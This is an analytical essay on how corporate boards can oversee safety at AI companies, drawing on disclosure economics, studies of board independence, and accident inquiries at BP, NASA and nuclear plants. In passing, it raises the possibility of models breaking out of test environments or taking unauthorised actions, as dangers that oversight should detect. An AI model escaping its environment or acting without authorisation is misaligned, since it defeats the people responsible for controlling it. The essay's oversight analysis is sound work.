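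The cut-off, c, solves an equation that Gietzmann and Ostaszewski take from Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*:

(1 − q) / q × (m − c) = average shortfall below c

Here q is the chance that the manager has a result and m is the average score. The shortfall is the number of points by which a score falls below c, or zero if the score is above c.

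Suppose that scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that managers have a result for 75% of models. Managers then report only scores above a cut-off of about 33. Of 12 models, for example, three would be untested, and three of the nine with results would score below 33. The board hears nothing about these six. The untested models would average 50 and the low-scoring ones about 17, so the board rates any model it hears nothing about at roughly 33, the average of the six. A manager with a score of 20 therefore gains by withholding it, while a manager with a score of 40 gains by reporting it. Because half of the unreported models are untested, the board cannot easily treat every silence as an admission of a bad score.

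If managers had results for 99% of models, the cut-off would fall to about 9. A board could therefore get managers to disclose much more bad news by finding out which tests took place, even before it saw any scores. A dated register of tests that managers could not alter would give the board this information. Without one, directors might not know how suspicious to be, because Dye assumes that investors know q, while a director of a young AI company would have to guess it.

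A second source of information also makes it harder for managers to hide bad results. Jung and Kwon considered investors who learn bad news independently. They suggest that managers who then disclose information showing that things are less bad than investors feared reveal that they had withheld it. In the example, suppose an employee tells the board that a model scored below 20. The board would now take silence to mean a score of about 7, so a manager with a result of 15 would want to disclose it, and its date would show how long the manager had withheld it. A manager who expected to lose their job over the earlier silence might still say nothing.

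In Dye's model, managers care about the share price, and disclosing their information would not change future earnings. But disclosing a bad safety result can stop a launch, so AI executives probably have a stronger motive to withhold information than the managers in his model.

### When nobody can check the claim

A manager who tells the board that "the remaining risk is low" is giving an opinion, and no record could prove it false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse this kind of statement with a model in which an informed sender can say anything and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They found that in equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria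 exist and supplied a correct proof, so the result holds.

Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The board wants to delay the release by one day for each point of risk, and the manager wants ten days less. Each is unhappy in proportion to the square of the gap between the delay they want and the delay they get. If the board believed the manager's exact figures, a manager who saw a risk of 50 would report 40. The board would learn to add ten, and the manager would subtract more, until the board could learn nothing about the risk from the figures.

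The manager can still credibly send one of two vague messages, however. "Low" covers risks from 0 to 70, and the board responds with a delay of 35 days, the average for that range. "High" covers risks from 70 to 100, and the board responds with a delay of 85 days. A manager who sees a risk of 90 wants a delay of 80 days, so they much prefer 85 to 35 and truthfully report "high". A manager who sees a risk of exactly 70 wants 60 days, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so they have no preference between the two messages.

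The manager in this example never lies to the board, but uses the same word for a model with a risk of 5 and a model with a risk of 65. If the manager wanted only two days less than the board, the board could receive up to five distinct messages. If the difference were 25 days or more, it would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel show that, in general, communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. Directors appointed for their commitment to safety may therefore get vaguer answers than a more commercially minded board would if the executives do not share that commitment.

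A board should therefore turn opinions into checkable statements where it can. For example, it could ask management to replace "the tests went well" with "the model failed 9 of 20 tests, and here are the logs." The number of approvals that OpenAI's directors reportedly heard about was also checkable, though it seems nobody checked it in time.

### How strict monitoring can reduce candour

A board both advises and monitors management, and Adams and Ferreira (2007) argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* that these roles conflict. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but the board can also use that information to monitor more intensively. Because an independent board is a tougher monitor, the chief executive may tell it less, so a board that is friendly to management can sometimes be the better choice.

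Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chief executive gains 10 from good advice on a release and loses 40 if the board blocks it. Sharing information then benefits the chief executive only if informed directors would block less than 25% of releases, since 25% of 40 is 10. A friendly board that would block 20% is therefore told everything and blocks that 20%. A strict board that would block 50% is told nothing, so unless it is willing to block releases blindly, it blocks none and has less control than the friendly board.

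The argument is plausible, and it gives reason to doubt that tougher directors are all a company needs, but it is a weak case for friendly directors at an AI company. The chief executive shares information in return for advice, and directors who know little about AI have little advice to offer on safety tests. If their advice is worth 1 instead of 10, the chief executive will stay silent unless they would block fewer than one release in 40, and a board that lenient would offer little protection. Adams and Ferreira also ask which board is best for shareholders, so their analysis leaves out the harm a dangerous model could do to people who own no shares.

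The chief executive's reluctance to share information matters only to the extent that the chief executive controls it. If test results go to directors automatically, a board loses little by being strict. Separating the board's advisory and monitoring roles might also help. Adams and Ferreira use their model to compare single boards with dual systems, in which one board manages the company and another supervises it. An AI company could have some directors advise on strategy and others monitor safety, but a chief executive who expected the two groups to talk to each other would be just as guarded with both.

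### Formal and real authority

Even a board that hears everything may not be making the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which depends on who has the information. A board that can legally reverse any release has formal authority over releases, but if it knows only what management tells it and always accepts management's recommendation, management has the real authority.

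Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including overload, urgent decisions and lenient rules. The first two are familiar at AI companies, where part-time directors have to follow frequent releases and a launch date may be days away when the board paper arrives. The directors then run out of time to form their own view, even if nobody misleads them.

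A board that investigates more can rely less on management, but it can also discourage managers, because Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates show less initiative when they have less real authority. Suppose the directors learn enough to judge 20% of releases for themselves, managers study 90% of releases properly, and the two are independent. Managers then effectively decide the 72% of releases that they have studied and the directors cannot judge. Another 8% go ahead without anyone understanding them.

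Suppose the directors raise their own share to 60%. If managers still studied 90% of releases, the gap would shrink to 4%. But managers who expect the board to overrule them may put in less effort, and if they studied only 70%, the gap would grow to 12%. Whether this happens depends on how much of the safety work is voluntary. A manager can't easily skip a test that the company requires, but looking for dangers that no required test covers takes initiative, which a board can hardly mandate.

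### What a sample of files can establish

Directors who don't want to rely on management's word can look at the records. Suppose a company has made 20 releases, two of which skipped the safety review, and a director picks five at random and asks for the files. The chance that all five are in order is 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16, or about 55%, so the director has about a 45% chance of finding a gap. With ten files, the chance rises to 76%.

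Finding no missing reviews in a sample of five releases is thus weak evidence that nobody skipped one. But an assistant could read 20 files in perhaps a few days, without any knowledge of AI. The director needs to sample from a complete list of releases, because a list of reviews would omit any release that was never reviewed.

Suppose the director reads all 20 files and finds that every model took the test and passed. How much this should reassure the board depends on how often the test catches a dangerous model. Suppose also that 10% of models are dangerous and 95% of safe models pass. The chance that a passing model is dangerous is the number of dangerous models that pass divided by the total number that pass. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 models.

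| | Test catches 60% of dangerous models | Test catches 20% of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| All models that pass | 895 | 935 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | about 4.5% | about 8.6% |

Before the test, a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. Passing the better test more than halves that chance, while passing the worse test barely changes it. The difference adds up over many releases. If a company tests 20 models, the chance that at least one dangerous model passes is about 56% with the better test and 81% with the worse one.

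The files would hardly help the board tell the two tests apart. Among 20 models, the better test would fail about two on average and the worse test about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The signatures and dates could be perfect for both tests. The board can therefore use records to determine whether people followed the process, but not whether the process detects danger.

To find that out, someone has to run the test on models already known to be dangerous. With ten such models, the better test would catch about six and the worse one about two. Even this is only an estimate, because a model that testers deliberately made dangerous may be easier to catch than one that became dangerous in a way nobody expected. The 10% starting figure is invented, and no company knows the real one.

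### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Most of these economic models assume that one party knows the truth. The seller in Grossman's model knows how many apples he has, but the managers of an AI company may not know whether their system is dangerous. A sceptical board can make them disclose every test result they have and still learn nothing about a danger that no test covers.

Managers can also choose how much to find out. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender has to acquire the information first, which usually takes money or effort. An AI company deciding whether to run a test also has to consider the delay that a bad result could cause. A register of tests makes it harder to hide a bad result, but it may also tempt managers to skip tests whose results they would have to report. A board that wants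 a register should therefore also set a list of required tests, chosen by someone other than the product managers.

Directors' lack of expertise is a problem even when managers know the truth and want to share it. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to research on ulcers. A patient might need four years of medical training to understand the contribution. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is easy to understand but hard to verify. A safety team can face the same problem when it reports test results to a board. The full results can be checked, but most directors cannot understand them. Directors can understand a one-sentence summary but have no way to check it. In practice, directors who receive the summary are in the situation Crawford and Sobel model, where claims cannot be verified, even though an expert with the full results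 would be in the one Grossman models, where they can.

Grossman's answer for qualities that are hard to describe is a warranty. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down, so a seller's promise to pay for breakdowns gives the buyer a reason to trust the car. A board could similarly make executives repay bonuses after a serious safety incident. This might discourage carelessness about ordinary failures, but it would do much less to prevent rare catastrophes, because the executives may have left by then and could never cover the damage.

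Unravelling also depends on how the board would respond to silence. Managers disclose bad results only if they expect the board to block the release when a result is missing. In 2023, OpenAI's directors learned that employees and a partner could undo even their most important decision, and managers who believe a board will back down have little reason to fear its suspicions. Directors may also be reluctant to assume the worst of people they work with, especially when many silences are innocent, as in Dye's model.

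In other respects, a board is better placed than the buyers and investors in these economic models. A buyer who distrusts a closed box of apples can only refuse to pay for it, but a board can order a test, talk to the people who ran it, hire someone to explain the results, and set the chief executive's pay.

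## What statistical studies of boards have found

Economic theory gives reasons to doubt that independent directors can oversee managers who control what the directors know. Researchers have tested parts of this idea with data from other industries, but most measured profits or share prices, and only a few measured anything resembling safety.

It is hard to tell from such data whether a board caused anything. A company in trouble may recruit outside directors to reassure investors, which would make outside directors look harmful even if they helped. The best evidence therefore comes from changes that companies did not choose. Between 1999 and 2003, US lawmakers and stock exchanges required listed companies to have only independent directors on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, and then a majority of independent directors on the whole board. An independent director has no significant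 financial or family ties to the company or its executives. Some companies had to change their boards to comply, while others already met the rules.

### When the rules forced companies to add outsiders

In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used these rules to estimate how outside directors affect a company's performance. They compared companies that fell short of the requirements in 2000 with companies that already met them, and measured how each group's performance had changed by 2005. The first group added outsiders because the law required it to, not in response to its performance, so the difference between the two groups' changes is probably an effect of the outsiders.

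They also had to measure how hard it was for an outsider to learn about each company, and used financial analysts as stand-ins for directors. They counted the analysts who forecast a company's earnings and measured how much the forecasts differed and how far the average forecast was from the actual result. They ranked the companies on each measure and averaged the ranks into an index from 0 to 1. A company scores close to 1 if few analysts follow it, their forecasts differ widely, and their average forecast is far from the actual result.

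Independent directors made no statistically significant difference on average. The picture changed when the researchers let the effect vary with the cost of information:

effect of adding outsiders = β + γ × information cost

One study found that outside directors helped companies that were easy to understand and harmed companies that were not. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) reports the results for a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors, including the change in Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets.

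| | Quarter of companies with the lowest information costs | Quarter with the highest information costs |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

Bowen and Taillard (2025) suggest that poorly informed directors harm companies by replacing directors who understood the business. In their study, some companies had to replace directors, while others could reclassify existing directors as independent, for example because a former employee had left at least three years earlier. Return on assets at the companies that replaced directors fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to the others, and their overheads rose. Both groups ended up with boards that counted as independent, so the difference probably came from losing particular people.

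These findings are weak evidence that independent directors are bad for AI companies, even though outsiders find those companies' safety tests hard to understand. The index measures how well analysts can predict earnings, so a large listed company with dozens of analysts could score well on it while its directors know almost nothing about its safety tests. A board that stopped a profitable but dangerous release would also count as a failure in these data, because profits would fall and nobody would record the accident it prevented.

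The pattern is still a reason to worry about adding outsiders without improving what they can find out. Tung points out that directors have much better access to a company than analysts do, and that managers influence how easy their company is to understand. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* supports the second point, finding that the information gap between insiders and outsiders changed at companies that had to make their boards more independent. An AI company's board should therefore not treat the company's opacity as fixed, since the board can order management to make test results easier to obtain and understand.

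### Whether independence or expertise can make up for poor information

A director can meet the legal definition of independence and still be close to the chief executive. Tung describes a study by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005, which looked for shared backgrounds in university, military service, region of origin, academic discipline and industry. When independent directors had more in common with the chief executive, the chief executive's pay fell by 10.2% less after a 20% fall in the share price, and the chief executive was less likely to be dismissed. This is a correlation, and Tung notes that Hwang and Kim did not account for some other sources of influence, such as whether the chief executive had helped to nominate the directors.

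The results on expertise depend on the kind. Duchin and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on company performance from directors having financial expertise, working in academia, or being executives or consultants at other companies. But *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) found less earnings management (adjusting the accounts to make profits look better) at companies whose audit committees included independent directors with experience in the same industry. Both findings can hold, because general credentials may do little for a company's overall results, while someone who knows the industry can spot a strange number in a document they are responsible for checking.

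For an AI company, this favours appointing someone who has run safety tests to the board's safety committee, rather than another distinguished executive. But industry is also one of Hwang and Kim's five shared backgrounds, and people who have tested frontier models have probably worked at one of a few companies, often with the managers they would have to question. A board could appoint one such person alongside directors from elsewhere, but even the expert would need to see the test logs. By Toner's account, OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter, so even independent, expert directors could not have questioned it beforehand.

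### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks are a useful comparison because they can make steady profits from a risk that later ruins them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. They scored each company's risk management from six pieces of information:

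- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

They combined these into an index, using a statistical method that gives more weight to features that tend to occur together. The main outcome they measured was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk was 4.7% across the sample.

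Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns in 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical distance from the average, had about 11% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against taking the size of these crisis-year estimates too literally. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction in tail risk was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. For an average bank, this would reduce a 4.7% fall on a bad day to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

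This is a correlation, though a fairly robust one. The 13% estimate compares each bank with itself over time, so a permanently cautious culture cannot explain it. But a bank that becomes more cautious may both take fewer risks and promote its risk officer. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that such changes could not entirely explain their results, but acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate. High-scoring banks also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted more fully for bank size.

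They also found that banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks in later years, and did not strengthen it any more than the others did. A frightening incident may therefore not be enough to make an AI company improve its controls.

The study is more useful to AI companies for what it measured than for its estimates. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished careful banks from careless ones. An AI company's board could apply the study's measures to its head of safety by checking whether that person is an executive, how their pay compares with the chief executive's, and how often they meet the directors. But only two of the six measures concern the board, so the benefits may have come mostly from the officer. Banks also have long records of losses from which to estimate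 risk, and a fall in share price captures much of the damage at a bank but would not if an AI model caused a catastrophe.

### What directors do in meetings

None of these studies shows what directors did with the information they received. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) came closer by using a year of minutes from companies partly owned by the Israeli government. The paper reports eleven companies, while a summary with the same title from the US National Bureau of Economic Research reports nine, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009.

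Directors asked for further information or an update on 8% of the issues they discussed, took an initiative on 8.1%, and disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach conclude that boards are active monitors. That conclusion is fair for a whole meeting, but it gives less assurance about any single agenda item. If an AI company's board discussed safety once per release and asked for more information at the same rate, it would do so for about one release in 12.

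The low rate of disagreement is hard to interpret. Managers may avoid proposing things the board would reject, and directors may settle their objections by phone before the meeting or simply defer. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's finding that boards saw only one option for 99% of the issues is more informative. If the board paper for the imaginary release with the crashed test networks had offered a choice between launching on time and spending a week on new tests, directors would have learned that there was something to retest.

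These figures describe what boards do, but they cannot show whether asking more questions led to better decisions. The sample is also small and unusual. The companies were partly owned by a government, which may want things other than profit, so their boards are a little more like nonprofit boards than most company boards are. However, their directors were not deciding whether to release a technology that few people understand. The study would be easy to repeat at any AI company willing to share its board minutes, because the method requires no other data.

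### Independent boards and workplace injuries

The closest evidence on safety is about workplace injuries. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang, describes their study of companies that had to move to an independent board under the 2003 rules. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at unaffected companies from the change at affected ones. For example, if injuries fell by three per 100 workers at affected companies and by two elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of one per 100 workers.

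Injury and illness rates at the affected companies' workplaces fell by 9% of the sample average, relative to the other companies. The probability of violating federal safety standards fell by 17% of its average. Guo and Wang also found that the affected companies spent more on safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to safety targets. Both are plausible ways for a board to reduce injuries without inspecting a factory.

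This is causal evidence if injuries at the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which there is some reason to doubt. Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say* reports that the affected companies had nearly 4.4 more cases per 100 full-time employees a year before the rules changed. They had more room to improve, and some might have improved anyway. A conference paper that used the same reforms found instead that injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards, and that these companies became less likely to link executives' pay to safety. Unless differences between the samples explain the conflict, it is unclear whether independence made workers safer.

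Who sits on the board may also matter. In a study of 266 listed US companies from 2002 to 2011, those with a higher proportion of women on their boards had fewer safety incidents, especially when the women sat on committees (described in Slack-Jorgensen 2025). One of the researchers told the Mendoza School of Business that boards with more women ask managers to report on workplace safety. If that explains the result, any board could do the same. But this is a correlation, and companies that care about safety may also be more likely to appoint women.

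None of these three studies tested whether a board safety committee reduces accidents, which matters most to an AI company. Even a clear benefit for factory workers would be a weak guide for AI companies, because factory injuries are frequent and easy to count, so a director can see that the rate has doubled without any technical knowledge. Guo and Wang also found larger benefits where long-term investors who favour good treatment of employees owned more of the company, and smaller benefits where competition was stronger. They suggest that competition already discourages companies from neglecting safety. That seems doubtful for AI companies, because competition also gives them a reason to release models sooner.

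Researchers could not settle the question by collecting the same data on AI companies. Suppose five of ten such companies had a board safety committee, and each company without one had a 20% chance of a serious incident each year. If a committee reduced that chance by 9%, as in Guo and Wang's result for injuries, researchers would need about 1,500 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If a committee halved the chance, they would still need about 40 years. The ten companies would also have to agree on what counts as a serious incident.

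## What accident investigations in other industries found about boards

Guo and Wang judged independent boards partly by injury rates, which are easy to count but can badly mislead a director. BP's injury rates were improving in the years before an explosion at one of its refineries killed 15 people. Investigators later read the reports BP's managers had sent to the board during those years, so the case gives a rare view of what directors knew before a disaster.

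### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* describes how a distillation tower flooded with flammable liquid, which shot out of a vent stack. The explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Many of the victims were in or around work trailers near the stack.

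The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP's board of directors to commission an independent review. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, former US secretary of state James Baker, studied how BP's leaders oversaw safety. It interviewed more than 700 people and examined all five of BP's US refineries. It did not look for the cause of the explosion or assign blame.

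The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety, an industry term unrelated to the "safety processes" of AI companies, means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. A refinery can improve at one while getting worse at the other, because handrails and safety boots don't keep a corroded pipe from leaking. BP treated its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

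### What BP's directors read

Each year, BP's managers sent a safety report to a board committee. The Baker Panel obtained these reports, and the table compares their coverage of injuries with their coverage of process safety.

| Report for | Injuries and deaths | Process safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Deaths down 38% | One of three key risks, after serious incidents at a site in Scotland |
| 2001 | Safety record in the industry's top quarter | Possible equipment failure still a high risk |
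| 2002 | Workforce deaths down 25% | No division had finished all the actions from its own accident investigations |
| 2003 | Injury frequency improved by 16% | Recent incidents reflected long-standing failings |
| 2004 | Injury frequency improved by 6% | No material improvement in widespread tolerance of rule-breaking |

The directors therefore did receive warnings, but these were mostly general statements, each with a management plan to deal with the problem. The good news came as figures that improved every year. Even after the explosion, managers told the committee that, excluding Texas City, performance was in line with BP's record of improvement.

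The directors could have caught one omission without knowing any chemistry, by comparing later reports with the one for 2002. In that report, managers said they would monitor overdue equipment inspections and the number of leaks. The panel found neither figure in any later report. During those years, leaks increased at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, and overdue inspections increased at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana.

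Managers also combined the data as they passed it up. Each refinery manager reported to the head of refining, who combined the reports for the head of refining and marketing, who combined them again for the chief executive. By the second step, the reports no longer showed how a particular refinery was doing. An AI company's directors would have the same problem if they received one set of safety results for all its models.

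The committee did receive one process safety figure from managers, who reported that major incidents involving equipment failures had fallen from 63 in 2002 to 37 in 2003. The panel objected that such accidents are too rare for yearly changes to mean much. This objection is not entirely convincing, because chance alone would seldom produce so large a fall. A better reason to doubt the improvement is that the panel believed BP's US refineries were probably under-reporting incidents, and the count would also fall if people stopped reporting them.

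BP's auditors focused on whether the required systems existed, and the panel saw little sign that they checked whether those systems worked. The same faults recurred across audits, but BP did not look for such patterns until 2006.

Investigators differed slightly over who had failed. The panel found that executive management either did not receive information about problems at particular refineries or did not respond to it effectively. Claims Journal (2007) reports that Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said much the same of BP's board of directors. The committee's reports suggest that the directors had both problems, since they never received the details of each refinery and did not respond effectively to the general warnings they did receive. But the panel never met the directors and saw only parts of the committee's minutes, so it could establish what they received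 far better than what they asked.

The panel acknowledged that it read these reports with hindsight. Anyone who knows that a refinery exploded will notice the sentence about equipment failure and skip the pages about other subjects. The panel also noted that other companies used injury rates in the same way, and most of their refineries did not explode. BP's reliance on injury rates left its directors poorly informed, but an inquiry into one company cannot show how much this raised the chance of an accident.

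According to Reliable Plant, Merritt hoped the two investigations would establish "a new standard of care" for boards. The panel measured BP's directors against best practice rather than the law. Courts later applied the law to directors in cases about Blue Bell's ice cream and Boeing's aircraft.

### When everyone watches the same number

The federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), watched injuries as BP's directors did, and concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that OSHA made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005. A second overseer adds little protection if it relies on the same indicator as the first.

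At an AI company, the equivalent might be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. This share is easy to measure and could improve with every release, but it does not show whether the model can break out of its test environment. If the safety team, the directors and an external evaluator all judged safety by refusals, all three could miss the same danger.

The Baker Panel proposed a temporary index that counted fires, explosions, hazardous releases, and the injuries and deaths they caused:

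index = incidents × 200,000 / hours worked

The score is the number of incidents per 200,000 hours of work, which is about what a hundred employees work in a year, so a plant with five incidents in 400,000 hours would score 2.5. A death counts as ten incidents. The panel also wanted leading indicators, which show that controls are weakening before anything goes wrong, and it gave BP six months to adopt a reasonable set. It thought a long search for perfect measures would do more harm than good.

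That advice suits AI companies, which have no perfect measures either. They could count how often a monitoring system failed or a model took an unauthorised action. But the panel also recommended that a significant part of refinery managers' pay depend on process safety, and a manager who could lose a bonus over a small fire has a reason not to report it. The index would therefore work better if someone outside the managers' chain of command compiled it.

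### An expert who reports to the directors

The Baker Panel wanted BP's board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years. The monitor would report to the directors each year on whether BP was carrying out the panel's ten recommendations, and the board would publish the reports. The panel also told the directors to work out what expertise they needed to challenge management's claims about process safety.

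In May 2007, the board appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired oil company executive who had served on the panel (BP, 2007). He knew what its recommendations meant, but because he had helped write them, he was unlikely to conclude that they were the wrong ones.

His appointment did not guarantee that BP would fix its refineries quickly. In October 2009, OSHA proposed fining BP about $87 million, largely for hazards at Texas City that it said BP had agreed to correct but had not. BP contested the fines. The monitor's remit also covered only the five refineries. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep a worker off the job. An expert with direct access to directors can tell them only about what they have asked the expert to examine.

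BP did change its board after the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) recommended appointing a director with expertise in process safety. The agency's *Status Change Summary* (2016) recorded that BP had added several directors with relevant backgrounds, and that the board's safety committee was reviewing a range of indicators and taking advice from an independent refinery expert. The agency closed the recommendation as acceptably met by other means. This shows that BP's directors were better equipped to question managers, but it does not show that the refineries had become safer.

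### How a warning shrank on its way up at NASA

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. NASA is a government agency without a corporate board, so the case is evidence about how information moves up a hierarchy, not about directors. The warning needed to reach the senior managers on the Mission Management Team.

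The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces what happened to engineers' doubts about damage to the shuttle. A group assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the crew was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. They briefed a lower-level group for 40 minutes, but the senior managers spent three minutes on the subject. Other engineers' emails about their worries never reached the senior managers.

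One slide from the longer briefing shows how readers can miss a serious doubt. According to its title, the test data indicated "conservatism", which suggested that the computer model was more likely to overstate the damage than understate it. The last line gave the foam's estimated size as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests behind the model. The foam was thus about 640 times larger than any piece for which the model had a record of predicting damage (investigators later put the figure at 400). Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, suggested that the title should have called the models irrelevant.

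As in the imaginary board paper about the crashed test networks, nobody had to write anything false. A reader without an engineering degree could still have asked how far this case was outside the conditions in which anyone had tested the model. Directors would do well to ask the same question about AI safety tests.

In hindsight the managers' confidence was mistaken, but it had some basis in experience, because foam had struck shuttles for 22 years and they had still come home. The investigators objected that managers had relied on past success instead of testing. They argued that managers should have to prove an operation safe, rather than engineers having to prove it dangerous. An AI company's board cannot apply that rule literally, since nobody can yet prove that a model is safe, but it could treat an unanswered question from the company's own testers as a reason to delay a release.

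### Who can waive a safety rule

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority. According to the investigators' summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the authority would have complete control over technical requirements and any waivers, which are permissions not to meet them. The shuttle's managers, who also had to worry about costs and launch dates, could then no longer exempt their own programme. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," one of the investigators, Stephen Turcotte, said in a report by Warwick.

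The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA had listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. NASA had safety offices, but the programmes they checked paid for their work. One official held four overlapping safety roles and had to independently assess his own activities.

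If OpenAI had had such an authority, with a record of every exemption from safety review, Murati and the directors could have checked what she says Altman told her about GPT-4 Turbo.

To support their proposal, the investigators cited the US Navy, which separates technical authority from programme management and had operated its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. They also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. It had helped bring the failure rate of the launches it verified to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the Navy and the Air Force may also have had larger budgets or more reliable designs.

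Independent reviewers can also misjudge risk. In 1996, an outside advisory panel reviewed NASA's plan to hand much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor and concluded that the change had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that cost-cutting was weakening NASA's ability to manage risk.

### Peer evaluation at nuclear plants

Within a year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran US nuclear reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The Baker Panel recommended INPO to BP as a source of expertise on safety measures and as a model for improving a whole industry.

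About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators at work, interview them and read maintenance records. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Because the evaluators do the same jobs elsewhere, they can recognise a badly run control room even if its paperwork is in order.

INPO sends the results to the company's chief executive. It also tells chief executives how their plants compare with others, so a poor grade is embarrassing among people whose opinion they value. A poor grade can also raise the company's premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting them. Behind all this is a shared fear that one serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

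This pressure can reach the top of a company. In 1987, the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO blamed the company's management as well as the operators, and the following year the company's president resigned and its chief executive retired. But the regulator, not INPO, closed the plant, although INPO had been inspecting the industry's plants for years.

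INPO does not publish its evaluations, although the regulator can read them. Secrecy probably makes staff more candid and companies more willing to admit outsiders. But people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade, and independent researchers cannot test whether poor grades predict accidents. US reactors have become more reliable since 1979, but regulation has also become stricter, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. Secrecy can also leave a company's own directors relying on the chief executive to tell them the result, unless they insist on reading the report or meeting the evaluators.

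AI companies would find this system harder to run. US nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly served separate regions and had little reason to hide their methods from one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting evaluator from a competitor could learn valuable secrets. An embedded external evaluator would avoid that problem but lack the influence of a fellow chief executive.

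### Which remedies need an agreed measure of safety

A board can adopt some of these remedies even if nobody agrees on how to measure safety. The table lists what people would have to settle before each remedy could work.

| Remedy | What people must agree on first |
|---|---|
| An incident index, or bonuses tied to safety | Which events count, and how serious each one is |
| Grades from peer evaluators | What good practice looks like |
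| An independent authority over waivers | Written requirements, even imperfect ones |
| An expert who reports to the directors | What the expert should examine |
| A list of overdue inspections, repairs and tests | Only the company's own deadlines |
| Separate results for each site or model | Nothing |

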